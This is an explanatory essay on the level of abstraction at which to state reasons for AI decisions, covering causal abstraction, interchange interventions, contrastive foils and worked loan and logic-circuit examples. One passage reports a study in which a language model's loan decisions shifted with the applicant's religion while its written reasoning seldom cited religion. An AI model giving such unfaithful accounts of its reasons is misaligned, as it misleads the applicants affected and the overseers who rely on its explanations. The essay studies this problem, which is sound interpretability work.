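# At which level of abstraction to state the reason for an AI decision

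## What it means to state a reason at a level

People explain the decisions of AI models in different terms. An engineer may cite the numbers a model computed on the way to its output, a computer scientist may cite the steps of a procedure, and a loan officer may say what the model "thought". Philosophers call these levels of explanation, and the question of which to use is older than AI. Biologists choose between molecules and organs, and psychologists between neurons and beliefs. The choice has become practical for AI models because people want reasons for decisions about loans, jobs and university places, and researchers who hold a model's files can record and alter anything that happens inside it. Philosophers of science have accounts of what makes something an explanation, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, can run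 experiments that show a proposed reason to be wrong.

### One refusal, four descriptions

Take an invented case. A lender passes loan applications to a language model, which answers "approve" or "refuse". One applicant earns $4,000 a month and would owe $1,800 a month in debt payments, the new loan included. The model refuses. Four people who have studied it explain why:

1. At the 24th of the network's 48 layers the activations had such-and-such values (a list of thousands of numbers follows), and the remaining layers turned them into a higher score for "refuse" than for "approve".
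2. The network's internal state at that layer lay far along a direction that marks heavy debt relative to income.
3. The network divided debt payments by income, got 45%, and refused because its limit is 40%.
4. The model judged that the applicant could not afford the loan.

All four could be right. The numbers in the first answer may put the state far along the direction in the second, and the position along that direction may encode the ratio in the third. If the model also responds sensibly to other evidence about what people can afford, "judged" may be a fair word for the whole process. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, illustrate this compatibility with a bushfire. Lightning and a discarded match are competing explanations of one fire, since it's very unlikely that both started it, but lightning and climate change don't compete, because one explains the fire at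 the level of weather and the other at the level of climate. In the loan case, the third answer competes with "the credit history was too short" but not with the list of activations.

A less detailed description is not always at a new level. Rounding every activation to two decimal places removes detail but adds no understanding, which is why Robertson and Wilson define levels by distinct explanatory questions rather than by amounts of detail. Some philosophers in their volume would stop talking about levels altogether. The loan case would still hold, because it requires only four answers that a person can state separately and check against one network, not a hierarchy of levels.

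An answer can be true but useless, as the list of activations is for nearly everyone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know a network's weights and architecture exactly and can compute its output for any input, but still don't understand the system. An answer can also be empty. "The application fell short of the model's standard" is true of every refusal, and the applicant learns nothing from it about the standard.

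Other answers give a false account of the computation, and these are harder to catch. Suppose the network compares debt payments with a fixed sum of $1,600 and never works out a ratio. The two rules agree for anyone who earns $4,000, since 40% of $4,000 is $1,600. A lender whose customers all earn about that much could check thousands of past decisions and find the ratio explanation confirmed nearly every time. But if our applicant earned $5,000, the ratio would drop to 36%, so the ratio rule would approve the loan while the fixed-sum rule would still refuse it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say an explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it yields the same outputs as the model, and *explanatory faithfulness* to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's.

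### Activations, layers and directions

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers, whose outputs are the intermediate steps one can check. A language model first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, and every layer computes new lists from the ones it receives. Each of these numbers is an activation, and a layer's activations together form a vector. The network uses the final vector to compute a score for each possible next token. If the only permitted answers are "approve" and "refuse", the decision is the answer with the higher score.

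A vector of two activations can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, and a vector of several thousand is an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the activations. The distance a vector extends along a direction of length one is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching entry of the direction. For activations (5, 10) and direction (0.6, 0.8), this is 3 + 8 = 11, which depends on both activations.

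Directions matter because a single unit's activation often lacks a clear meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts that early work on image networks suggested that individual units stood for things like *red* or *vertical edge*. Larger models cast doubt on this, and many researchers now suppose that a network spreads each feature over many units, as one of a great number of nearly perpendicular directions.

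### Reasons as answers to what-if questions

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of others. Its small example is a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The variable B1 is 1 if the first two inputs match and 0 if they don't. The same rule sets B2 from the last two inputs, and the output C from B1 and B2. When all four inputs are 0, B1, B2 and C are all 1.

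An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the variable's own rule, and lets everything downstream run as usual. In the circuit, holding B2 at 0 makes C drop to 0, even though the last two inputs still match.

The third answer about the loan is also a causal model. Its variables are income, debt payments, ratio and decision. Its rules are that the ratio equals payments divided by income and that the decision is "refuse" if the ratio exceeds 0.40. If we set the ratio to 0.35 and leave income and payments unchanged, the decision becomes "approve". The network is a causal model too, a very large one whose variables are its activations and whose rules are the arithmetic of its layers. We call the network the low-level model and the ratio rule the high-level model. The high-level model is true of the network when interventions on the two have matching effects, a relation called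 causal abstraction.

This reasoning rests on the interventionist account of explanation, which the philosopher James Woodward set out in 2003. On this account, explaining an outcome means stating what would have to differ for the outcome to differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, such an explanation needs a true generalization that links cause to effect and the actual value of the cause, which together must answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. In the loan case, the generalization is the 40% limit and the actual value is 45%. Together they show that the applicant would get the loan at 39% but would still be refused at 60%.

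The account also excludes irrelevant factors. If a man takes birth control pills, they don't explain why he isn't pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. Similarly, if the network would refuse our applicant whoever the employer was, the employer is not part of the reason, even if it appears prominently on the form.

Hitchcock and Woodward count a manipulation as an intervention on a variable only if it influences the outcome through that variable alone. Writing a higher income on the application fails this test as an intervention on the ratio, because income might also affect the decision in another way, such as through a minimum income for all borrowers. An approval would then show little about the effect of the ratio. Setting the ratio inside the network, if one can find where the network holds it, avoids this problem.

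In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) provide a real case in which a feature is present and the what-if answers are still mostly "no change". They gave 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications to Gemma 3, an open Google model with 48 layers. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan and location, but one applicant had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. The two groups' approval rates were 27.13% and 27.27%. Only 22 pairs got different answers, of which 10 favored one group and 12 the other.

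The results inside the network were different. For each pair, the researchers subtracted one activation vector from the other at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and averaged the differences at each layer. The length of the average difference grew from almost zero at the first layer to about 1,200 at the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 at the last. The researchers then added multiples of the average difference to the activations. Adding forty times the average difference at layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all of 32 approved applications with White-associated names into refusals. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction for refused applications with Black-associated names had much less effect.

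That effect came from a push far larger than any change of name produces. At layer 24 the average difference is about one percent of the size of the vectors it comes from, and the intervention used forty times that difference. It shows that the direction can alter a decision, but in the paired applications a change of name seldom did. An answer like number 2, "the network registered the applicant's race", could therefore be accurate for thousands of refusals but be the reason for very few of them. In 12 pairs, the application with the White-associated name was approved and its twin was refused. The name made the difference for those twelve refused applicants, although that alone doesn't settle whether race was what mattered about the name.

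Answering what-if questions is a weak requirement, and all four descriptions of the loan may meet it. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) doubts that the account, as first formulated, could ever favour a high-level explanation over a detailed physical one. Woodward (2018) replies in *Explanatory Autonomy* with further conditions, including proportionality, which requires that a cited cause be neither more specific nor more general than what the effect depends on.

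### Marr's levels, and a different sense of "abstract"

The neuroscientist David Marr published the best-known scheme of levels for information-processing machines in 1982. The computational level describes what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level describes how the machine represents its inputs and outputs and the procedure it uses to get from one to the other. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, uses a cash register as an example. Its computational level is the theory of addition, its algorithm is to add the least significant digits first and carry, and its implementation is wires and transistors.

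For neural networks, Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them at the implementation level, where little remains to discover. The open questions are at the algorithmic and computational levels. The first answer about the loan therefore belongs to the implementation level and the third to the algorithmic level. The second connects these two levels by tying a pattern of activations to something the algorithm might use. The fourth is harder to place. It is computational if it describes the task of sorting people by whether they can repay, but a claim that the model holds something like a belief goes beyond Marr's scheme and needs separate evidence.

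Three levels are also too few for some purposes. Geiger and colleagues mention stochastic gradient descent, a standard method for training networks. Adam is a more specific version of it, and a Python program that runs Adam is even more specific, down to the exact size of the steps. Someone who cites "the algorithm" still has to decide how specifically to describe it.

"High-level" has a second meaning that causes confusion. People say that a network has learned a high-level feature when the feature stands for something abstract, such as honesty, rather than something concrete, such as a vertical edge. This meaning concerns the concept and has no bearing on the level of the description. Williams and colleagues separate the *vehicle* of a representation, the internal pattern that has the causal effects, from its *content*, the thing it stands for. A direction that stands for "trustworthy applicant"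 and a direction that stands for "income in dollars" are the same sort of vehicle, so citing either one explains the decision at the same level. A single content, such as "income in dollars", can also appear in all four answers about the loan: spread over the activations, along a direction, as a variable in the ratio rule, or as something the model "took into account".

The two groups disagree about whether a network has one correct description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a model's learned internal structure gives a single ideal explanation of its behaviour, which proposed explanations match more or less closely. Williams and colleagues reject the search for one true way of dividing a network into parts, and would choose among divisions by purpose, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. This disagreement matters less than one might expect for someone who has to give a reason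 for a refused loan, because even if several divisions are legitimate, a network that compares debts with $1,600 does not compute a ratio under any sensible one.

### The reason that produced the decision and the reason that would support it

A debt ratio of 45% can justify refusing a loan, even if the network ignored the ratio and refused because of the applicant's postcode. In ordinary speech, "the reason" can mean either the consideration that would justify a decision or the factor that caused it, so a lender who owes an applicant a reason can confuse the two without noticing.

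Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found language models doing something close to this. They ran pairs of loan applications that differed in one attribute, and checked whether the model's written reasoning cited that attribute as a reason for its answer. In one pair, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused one application and approved the other, though they differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the refusal and as a concern outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of responses.

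The ratio may still have been among the causes, since the model might have approved both applications if the ratio had been much lower. But it cannot explain why one applicant got the loan and the other didn't, because it was the same for both. An average effect of 3.7 points also means that religion did not change the outcome for most applicants, so the finding supports claims about the model's general tendency and the particular pairs that flipped, but provides little evidence about any other refusal. A test on inputs and outputs also cannot show which internal variable carried religion's influence, and finding that out requires interventions inside the network.

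Someone who has to state the reason for a decision, or judge a reason already given, first specifies exactly which decision is in question and writes the rival reasons as causal models. They then test each model by intervening on the network, checking for the ways a false reason can pass. If reasons at several levels pass the tests, they choose how general a reason to give and which details to leave out. Finally, they name the variable without claiming more than the tests support, and write the reason down for the person who will use it.

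## Fixing the decision and writing down rival reasons

An applicant who asks "Why did the model refuse me?" could be asking several questions. The philosopher Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, gives the example of a famine in India. A farmer blames the drought, and an official at the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. Both can be right, because they are making different comparisons. The drought explains why the famine came this year and not in other years, while the missing reserves explain why it struck India and not other countries. Philosophers call the alternative that didn't happen the *foil*.

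### This output rather than which other?

The loan applicant from the previous section earns $4,000 a month and would owe $1,800. Suppose the network really uses the ratio rule with its 40% limit. If we compare this applicant with an approved one who also earns $4,000 but would owe only $1,200, the debt payments made the difference. If we compare them with an approved applicant who would also owe $1,800 but earns $6,000, income made the difference. The decision and the rule are the same in both comparisons, but the correct reason depends on which approved applicant is the foil.

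On Lipton's account, we explain why one thing happened rather than another by citing a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the foil, the thing that didn't happen. Smith's untreated syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of the disease, as long as Jones didn't have untreated syphilis too. Lipton concedes that his account is incomplete, in part because real cases usually differ in several relevant ways. An experimenter can avoid this problem by building pairs of cases that differ in one respect, like the loan applications that differed only in religion.

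People who ask why seldom say which foil they have in mind. When the bank robber Willie Sutton was asked why he robbed banks, he replied that this was where the money was. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, point out that he explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. In their experiment with 200 people and 15 short scenarios, the foils people attributed to a questioner correlated strongly with what others thought could have happened instead (0.82), and less strongly with expectations formed before the event (0.58). Language models were less dependable, with GPT-5.2 choosing the most common human answer in 10 of the 15 scenarios. Writing the foil down is safer than leaving the reader, or a model that drafts the explanation, to infer it.

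Experiments on a network's internals also have foils. An *interchange intervention* runs the network on one input, the base, while setting an internal variable to the value it takes on another input, the source. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, take "The Colosseum is in" as the base. The experiment finds the parts of the network that deal with the landmark if the source is "The Louvre is in", and the parts that register the language if the source is an Italian translation. Neither source reveals parts that respond only to what it shares with the base.

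A poor choice of foil can make a group of neurons look more informative than it is. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small language model two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the chosen neurons the values they take on a different capital question, the margin barely changed. These neurons have nearly the same values on every question. They help explain why the model answers as well as it does rather than worse, but apparently not why it answers "Paris" rather than "Stockholm".

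### Over which inputs, and do mistakes count?

A reason also needs a stated range of inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that results from interchange interventions hold only for the kind of prompts used. Income and debt should vary independently across the test applications, so that the results can distinguish the ratio rule from the $1,600 rule.

A change of inputs can also make one computation look like several. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to answer D. They sorted tokens into four bands by how common they were in the training text and extracted a separate *circuit*, a part of the network that suffices for the task, for each band. The circuits differed, and those for rare tokens were larger. The models still appear to copy rare and common tokens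 in the same way, because connections found for one band also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest of five models a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules, so the failure to find one here is some evidence that these models use a single mechanism.

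Researchers often study only the inputs that a model gets right. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) do so in *Bucketing the Good Apples* to separate failures of the explanation from failures of the model. This restriction excludes few inputs when the model is nearly always right, as theirs was on a logic task (99.7%). It excludes more in Yavuz's second experiment, which used 20 two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from there to the villain, Scar. Three small models answered only 11 or 12 correctly. The errors that the restriction leaves out typically came from stopping halfway, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

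When a loan is refused, there may be no agreed right answer, and an applicant who suspects a mistake wants that mistake explained. So the inputs have to include cases like the disputed one, whether or not the model got them right.

### From "a risk" to a causal model

"Because the applicant was a risk" can't be tested until we specify what risk depends on and what depends on it. A causal model must define the variables, their possible values and their rules. One version has a variable *risk* with the values "high" and "low". Risk is high if debt payments exceed 40% of income, and the decision is "refuse" if risk is high. In one rival version, risk is high if payments exceed $1,600, and in another, it is high if the credit history is shorter than two years. All three fit the original phrase, and if the applicant's history is short, all three fit the refusal.

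The values a variable can take are part of the claim. If risk can only be high or low, the network treats the risk of an applicant at 45% and one at 60% the same from that step on. If risk is a number that the network later weighs against something else, such as the size of the deposit, the applicant at 45% might get the loan when the one at 60% would not.

Writing at least two versions of the reason before testing is important, because passing a test means little if the obvious alternative would have passed too. There is no set method for finding the alternatives. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have no systematic way to choose which algorithms to try.

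### Same decisions, different steps

Some rival reasons predict the same decision on every input, so varying the applications can't separate them. Li and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, to compute (o1 AND o2) OR o3, where each term is true or false. The formula (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3) always gives the same result. Because the training rewarded only right answers, the network could have learned either formula.

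In a loan example, let o1 mean that the applicant has a steady job, o2 a clean credit record, and o3 a guarantor. The first formula is then an *own-merit rule*, which approves applicants who qualify by themselves or have a guarantor. Its intermediate variable is OWN = o1 AND o2. The second is a *two-check rule*, which requires applicants to pass a job check and a credit check. Having a guarantor is enough to pass both checks, so the intermediate variables are JOB = o1 OR o3 and CREDIT = o2 OR o3.

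| o1 (job) | o2 (record) | o3 (guarantor) | OWN | JOB | CREDIT | Decision under both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |

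An intervention can distinguish these rules, although no number of past decisions can. In this example, the base is an applicant with a job, a poor record and no guarantor (1, 0, 0), and the source is an applicant with no job, a clean record and no guarantor (0, 1, 0). Both rules refuse both applicants. OWN is 0 for both, so copying it from the source to the base changes nothing. CREDIT is 1 for the source, and copying it into the base, where JOB is already 1, produces an approval.

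One such swap isn't enough, because a part of the network that merely stored o2 would also produce an approval. Using more sources helps, so the next table gives the decision for the base applicant (1, 0, 0) after a single variable takes its value from each of three sources in turn.

| Variable copied | From (0, 1, 0) | From (0, 0, 1) | From (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWN | refuse | refuse | approve |
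| CREDIT | approve | approve | approve |
| o2 alone | approve | refuse | approve |
| o3 alone | refuse | approve | refuse |

Each row has a different pattern, so the three swaps together can show which of these four variables a given part of the network holds. Li and colleagues used interventions of this kind and found that their network uses the first formula.

### How many rivals survive?

Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations that passed their tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They first started from the network and listed every circuit that could compute XOR on its own, then every way of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fit their activations. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 readings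 each. They then started from the algorithm, taking two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate variables. A placement counted only if the network's output matched the algorithm's prediction on every interchange intervention, which is an *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) of 100%. Both algorithms had placements that passed, 159 in total.

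As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of placements, but only up to about four gates.

These totals exaggerate how many different reasons there are. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only put the same algorithm in different neurons, which doesn't matter to a loan applicant. Some of the gate readings also differ only in cases that no input can produce. In one listed circuit, two early neurons compute "not both" and "neither", and a later neuron can be read equally well as the OR of those two or as a copy of "not both". The two readings differ only if "neither" is true and "not both" is false, which only an intervention could cause. Still, the two algorithms that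 reached 100% IIA are real rivals, and they survived interventions.

In larger models, too, more than one set of neurons can be enough to change the answer. When Yavuz copied 12 neurons' activations from a run on only the first step of the *Lion King* question, the answer changed from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. In some of the questions where copying the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it on their own. This happened in 3 of 10 such questions for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third.

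Researchers disagree about whether such alternatives amount to one mechanism. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, analysed GPT-2 small on sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", using thousands of combinations of settings, each taken from a published implementation. Two analyses picked at random led to different statements about the model 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers. The circuits Mahale found also behaved differently, agreeing with one another barely more than chance, unlike the copying circuits that Makou and colleagues compared. The results may conflict because Mahale varied the method of analysis, while Makou and colleagues varied the inputs. Mahale's statements concern where the computation happens and how widely it is spread, in one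 small model on one task. The results are a good argument against giving "the late layers did it" as a reason, but they don't show that analysts would disagree about the algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether a reason has to be unique. If an explanation only has to predict a network's behavior or help people control it, several can be acceptable. If it has to be the only one, current tests are too weak, and preferring the simplest candidate didn't single one out in their experiments. They add that uniqueness may be unattainable, as in physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

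The level at which to state a reason depends on the what-if questions the reason must support. The own-merit and two-check rules lead to the same advice about getting a job, repairing a credit record or finding a guarantor, so an applicant who wants to know what to change can rely on either. The choice between them matters to an applicant who asks "Did I fail a credit check?" or an engineer who plans to alter that check, because only one of the rules contains it.

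### When two reasons are one

Some rival reasons differ only in wording. "Debt takes more than 40% of income" and "less than 60% of income is left after debt" use different variables, but each variable determines the other. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. The two statements about debt meet this criterion, but the own-merit and two-check rules don't, since a network can compute OWN without computing CREDIT.

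The verdict depends on how much detail the interpretations include. If a reason mentions only inputs and outputs, every network that makes the same decisions implements it, and the two loan rules count as the same rule. If the reason is the entire network, hardly any other network shares it.

Sun and Toneva tested a measure of equivalence, called *congruity*, on networks built to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list first and two that look for duplicates, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity is near 1 when the internal representations of two groups of networks can't be told apart and near 0 when they can always be told apart. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting algorithms and those that look for duplicates. So "It sorts the list and then checks it" is a fair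 description of all four sorting algorithms, even though they differ in detail.

On the John-and-Mary task, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of language models and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. This is consistent with earlier studies that had found different circuits in the two families. A reason established for a small Pythia model may therefore also hold for a larger one, though the score does not identify that reason.

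## When a high-level model is an abstraction of a network

Medical researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but raising it led to more heart disease in some experiments and less in others. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) traces the conflict to the choice of variable. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect on heart disease.

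A reason for a refused loan can have the same defect. Suppose the reason given is total debt payments, but the network counts credit card payments against an applicant and mortgage payments in the applicant's favor. Then "What if the total were $300 lower?" has no single answer either, and no experiment on the network could confirm the reason. The theory of causal abstraction gives the conditions that must hold between a network and a smaller model for such questions to have answers and for those answers to be right.

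### Two routes to one result

Call the network L and the high-level model H. An intervention i on the network produces an altered network, L_i, and Run(L_i) is the full list of values its variables take when it runs. Two maps connect L to H. The state map τ (tau) converts a list of the network's values into values for the variables of H. The intervention map ω (omega) converts an intervention on the network into an intervention on H. The high-level model is an *exact transformation* of the network if

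τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every allowed intervention i. On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the high-level model. Both routes have to end at the same values.

In the loan case, suppose a single activation holds the debt ratio. The intervention i sets it to 0.35 for the applicant who earns $4,000 and would owe $1,800, and ω(i) is "set the ratio to 0.35". Running the ratio rule with that change gives an income of $4,000, payments of $1,800, a ratio of 0.35 and the decision "approve". The network's values after i must translate into exactly these four. If the network still refuses the loan, the ratio rule is not an abstraction of it.

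Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformations for probabilistic models. A network's computation is deterministic once the input is fixed, so the simpler version above, which Geiger, Harding and Icard use, is enough here. The original definition also requires two things of ω. First, every intervention on H must have at least one counterpart in the network, so each what-if question about H corresponds to an experiment that someone could run. Second, if one network intervention extends another by fixing further variables, its translation must either extend the other's translation or be the same.

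Whether a high-level model is an abstraction of a network depends on which interventions are allowed. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, and two advertisements that influence how they vote. The high-level model replaces the individual votes with a total for each group. This simplification works if the only allowed interventions are to run or withhold the advertisements. But if we force voter 3 to vote yes, no change to the high-level model matches, because the group's total isn't determined until all 33 votes are fixed.

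### How unrelated models can pass

Beckers and Halpern also show that exact transformation is too permissive as a definition of abstraction. If each model has only one possible input and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, any two models are exact transformations of each other, even if one describes loan decisions and the other describes the tides.

A less extreme case compares two models of the variables X1 and X2. In one model X2 copies X1, and in the other the variables are independent. Suppose we may set X1 in the copying model, but in the independent model we may only set both variables at once, to the same value. If ω matches "set X1 to 1" with "set both to 1", each model is an exact transformation of the other, even though X1 affects X2 in only one of them.

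This works only because someone was free to choose a convenient ω, so Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ instead. Fixing some of the network's variables leaves a set of states the network could be in. If τ maps that set to exactly the high-level states in which the ratio is 0.35, the intervention counts as setting the ratio to 0.35. If the result matches no high-level intervention, the comparison leaves the network intervention out.

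They also require every state of the high-level model to correspond to some state of the network. Otherwise a reason could include a "fraud alarm" that is off in every state the network can be in, along with any claim about what happens when the alarm is on.

### One group of units per variable

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network the ratio is. Beckers and Halpern defined *constructive abstraction*, which adds a location for each variable. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes it as perhaps the paradigmatic kind of causal abstraction.

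A constructive abstraction starts from an alignment map. The map assigns each high-level variable X a group of network units, Π_X, and a rule, π_X, that converts the group's activations into a value of X. The groups cannot overlap. Units that correspond to no variable go into a remainder group, which is left out of the comparison. Together, the rules make up τ, which determines ω. H is a constructive abstraction of L if the two routes then agree.

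*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this theory and applies it to methods for studying networks. It proves that any alignment of this kind breaks down into three operations: dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values. To get from a network to "the applicant's debt ratio was high", for example, we might drop the units that process grammar, merge two hundred units into one variable, and merge every ratio above 0.40 into the value "high".

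### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate constructive abstraction with a 13-unit network that solves a task from psychology. The network takes two pairs of objects as input and outputs yes if the objects within each pair are equal in both pairs or unequal in both pairs, and no otherwise.

We'll use inputs that are 0 or 1. The high-level model is the small circuit from the first example of a causal model. B1 and B2 each record whether one pair of inputs matches, and C records whether B1 and B2 are equal.

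The network has four inputs (x1 to x4), two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer computes

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

h3 = max(0, x3 − x4) and h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

If the first pair is equal, h1 and h2 are both 0. If it is unequal, one of them is 1 and the other is 0. Their sum, p = h1 + h2, is therefore 0 for an equal pair and 1 for an unequal pair. In the same way, q = h3 + h4 indicates whether the second pair is unequal.

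The second hidden layer computes max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q. The output unit adds the first two of these, which gives the size of the difference between p and q, and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

The answer is yes if y is 0 and no if y is above 0.

| Input pairs | p | q | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
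| One equal, one unequal | 1 and 0, in either order | | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | no |
| Both unequal | 1 | 1 | max(0, −1.98) = 0 | yes |

The last two output weights have to be −0.99. With +0.99, two unequal pairs would give 1.98, which is the wrong answer. The larger version of this network in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues subtracts the same two terms, and there the subtraction is needed. Its inputs are shapes coded as random numbers, so two unequal pairs can be unequal by different amounts. If p is 3 and q is 5, the difference between them is 2, and only the subtraction brings the output down to 0. With weights of −1, one equal and one unequal pair would also give 0. Weights of −0.99 leave a hundredth of the difference, which distinguishes that case from two unequal pairs.

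The alignment map between the circuit and the network is short:

| High-level variable | Units | Rule for its value |
|---|---|---|
| The four inputs | x1, x2, x3, x4 | The input itself |
| B1 | h1, h2 | 1 if h1 = h2, otherwise 0 |
| B2 | h3, h4 | 1 if h3 = h4, otherwise 0 |
| C | y | 1 if y is 0 or less, otherwise 0 |
| (none) | The second hidden layer | |

The rule for B1 is reliable only for values that some input produces, which are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we forced h1 and h2 to 0.5 each, the rule would classify the pair as equal because the two numbers match. But p would be 1, so the network would continue as it does for an unequal pair. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore leave the rule undefined for values that no input produces. A claim of abstraction established this way doesn't cover what the network would do if someone pushed its activations far outside their normal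 range.

### Swapping one variable by hand

An interchange intervention stays within that range because it takes its values from real runs. To test whether h1 and h2 together hold B1, we run the network on the base input with both units fixed at their values from the source input. We then run the circuit on the base input with B1 fixed at its value from the source input, and compare the two outputs.

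In this example, the base is (0, 1, 0, 0) and the source is (1, 1, 0, 1). In the circuit, B1 is 1 for the source because its first pair is equal, and B2 is 1 for the base because its second pair is equal. The circuit therefore predicts a yes when the source's B1 replaces the base's. The table shows what the network does when we swap both h1 and h2, and when we swap only h1.

| Run | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | p | q | y | Answer |
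|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no change | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Source, no change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Base with h1 and h2 from source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Base with only h1 from source | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no |

Swapping both units produces the predicted yes. The network outputs no for both the base and the source, so the yes can't be a copy of either output. Swapping only h1 fails because h2 still holds a 1, which marks the base's first pair as unequal.

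One swap is weak evidence, so we repeat it for every pair of base and source inputs. The 16 possible inputs give 256 pairs, and the IIA is the share of these pairs for which the network's output matches the circuit's.

If we swap both units, p always comes from the source and q from the base, as the circuit requires. All 256 swaps match, so the IIA is 100%.

If we swap only h1, the first pairs of the base and the source determine whether the outputs match. Each cell of the next table therefore stands for 16 swaps, which differ only in their second pairs.

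| Base's first pair | Source 0, 0 | Source 0, 1 | Source 1, 0 | Source 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | match | fail | match | match |
| 0, 1 | fail | match | match | fail |
| 1, 0 | match | fail | match | match |
| 1, 1 | match | fail | match | match |

Eleven of the 16 cells match, for an IIA of 69%. We have to compare this with the 50% we would get by swapping nothing. If we leave the network alone, its output still matches the prediction whenever the first pair is equal in both the base and the source or unequal in both, which is half the time.

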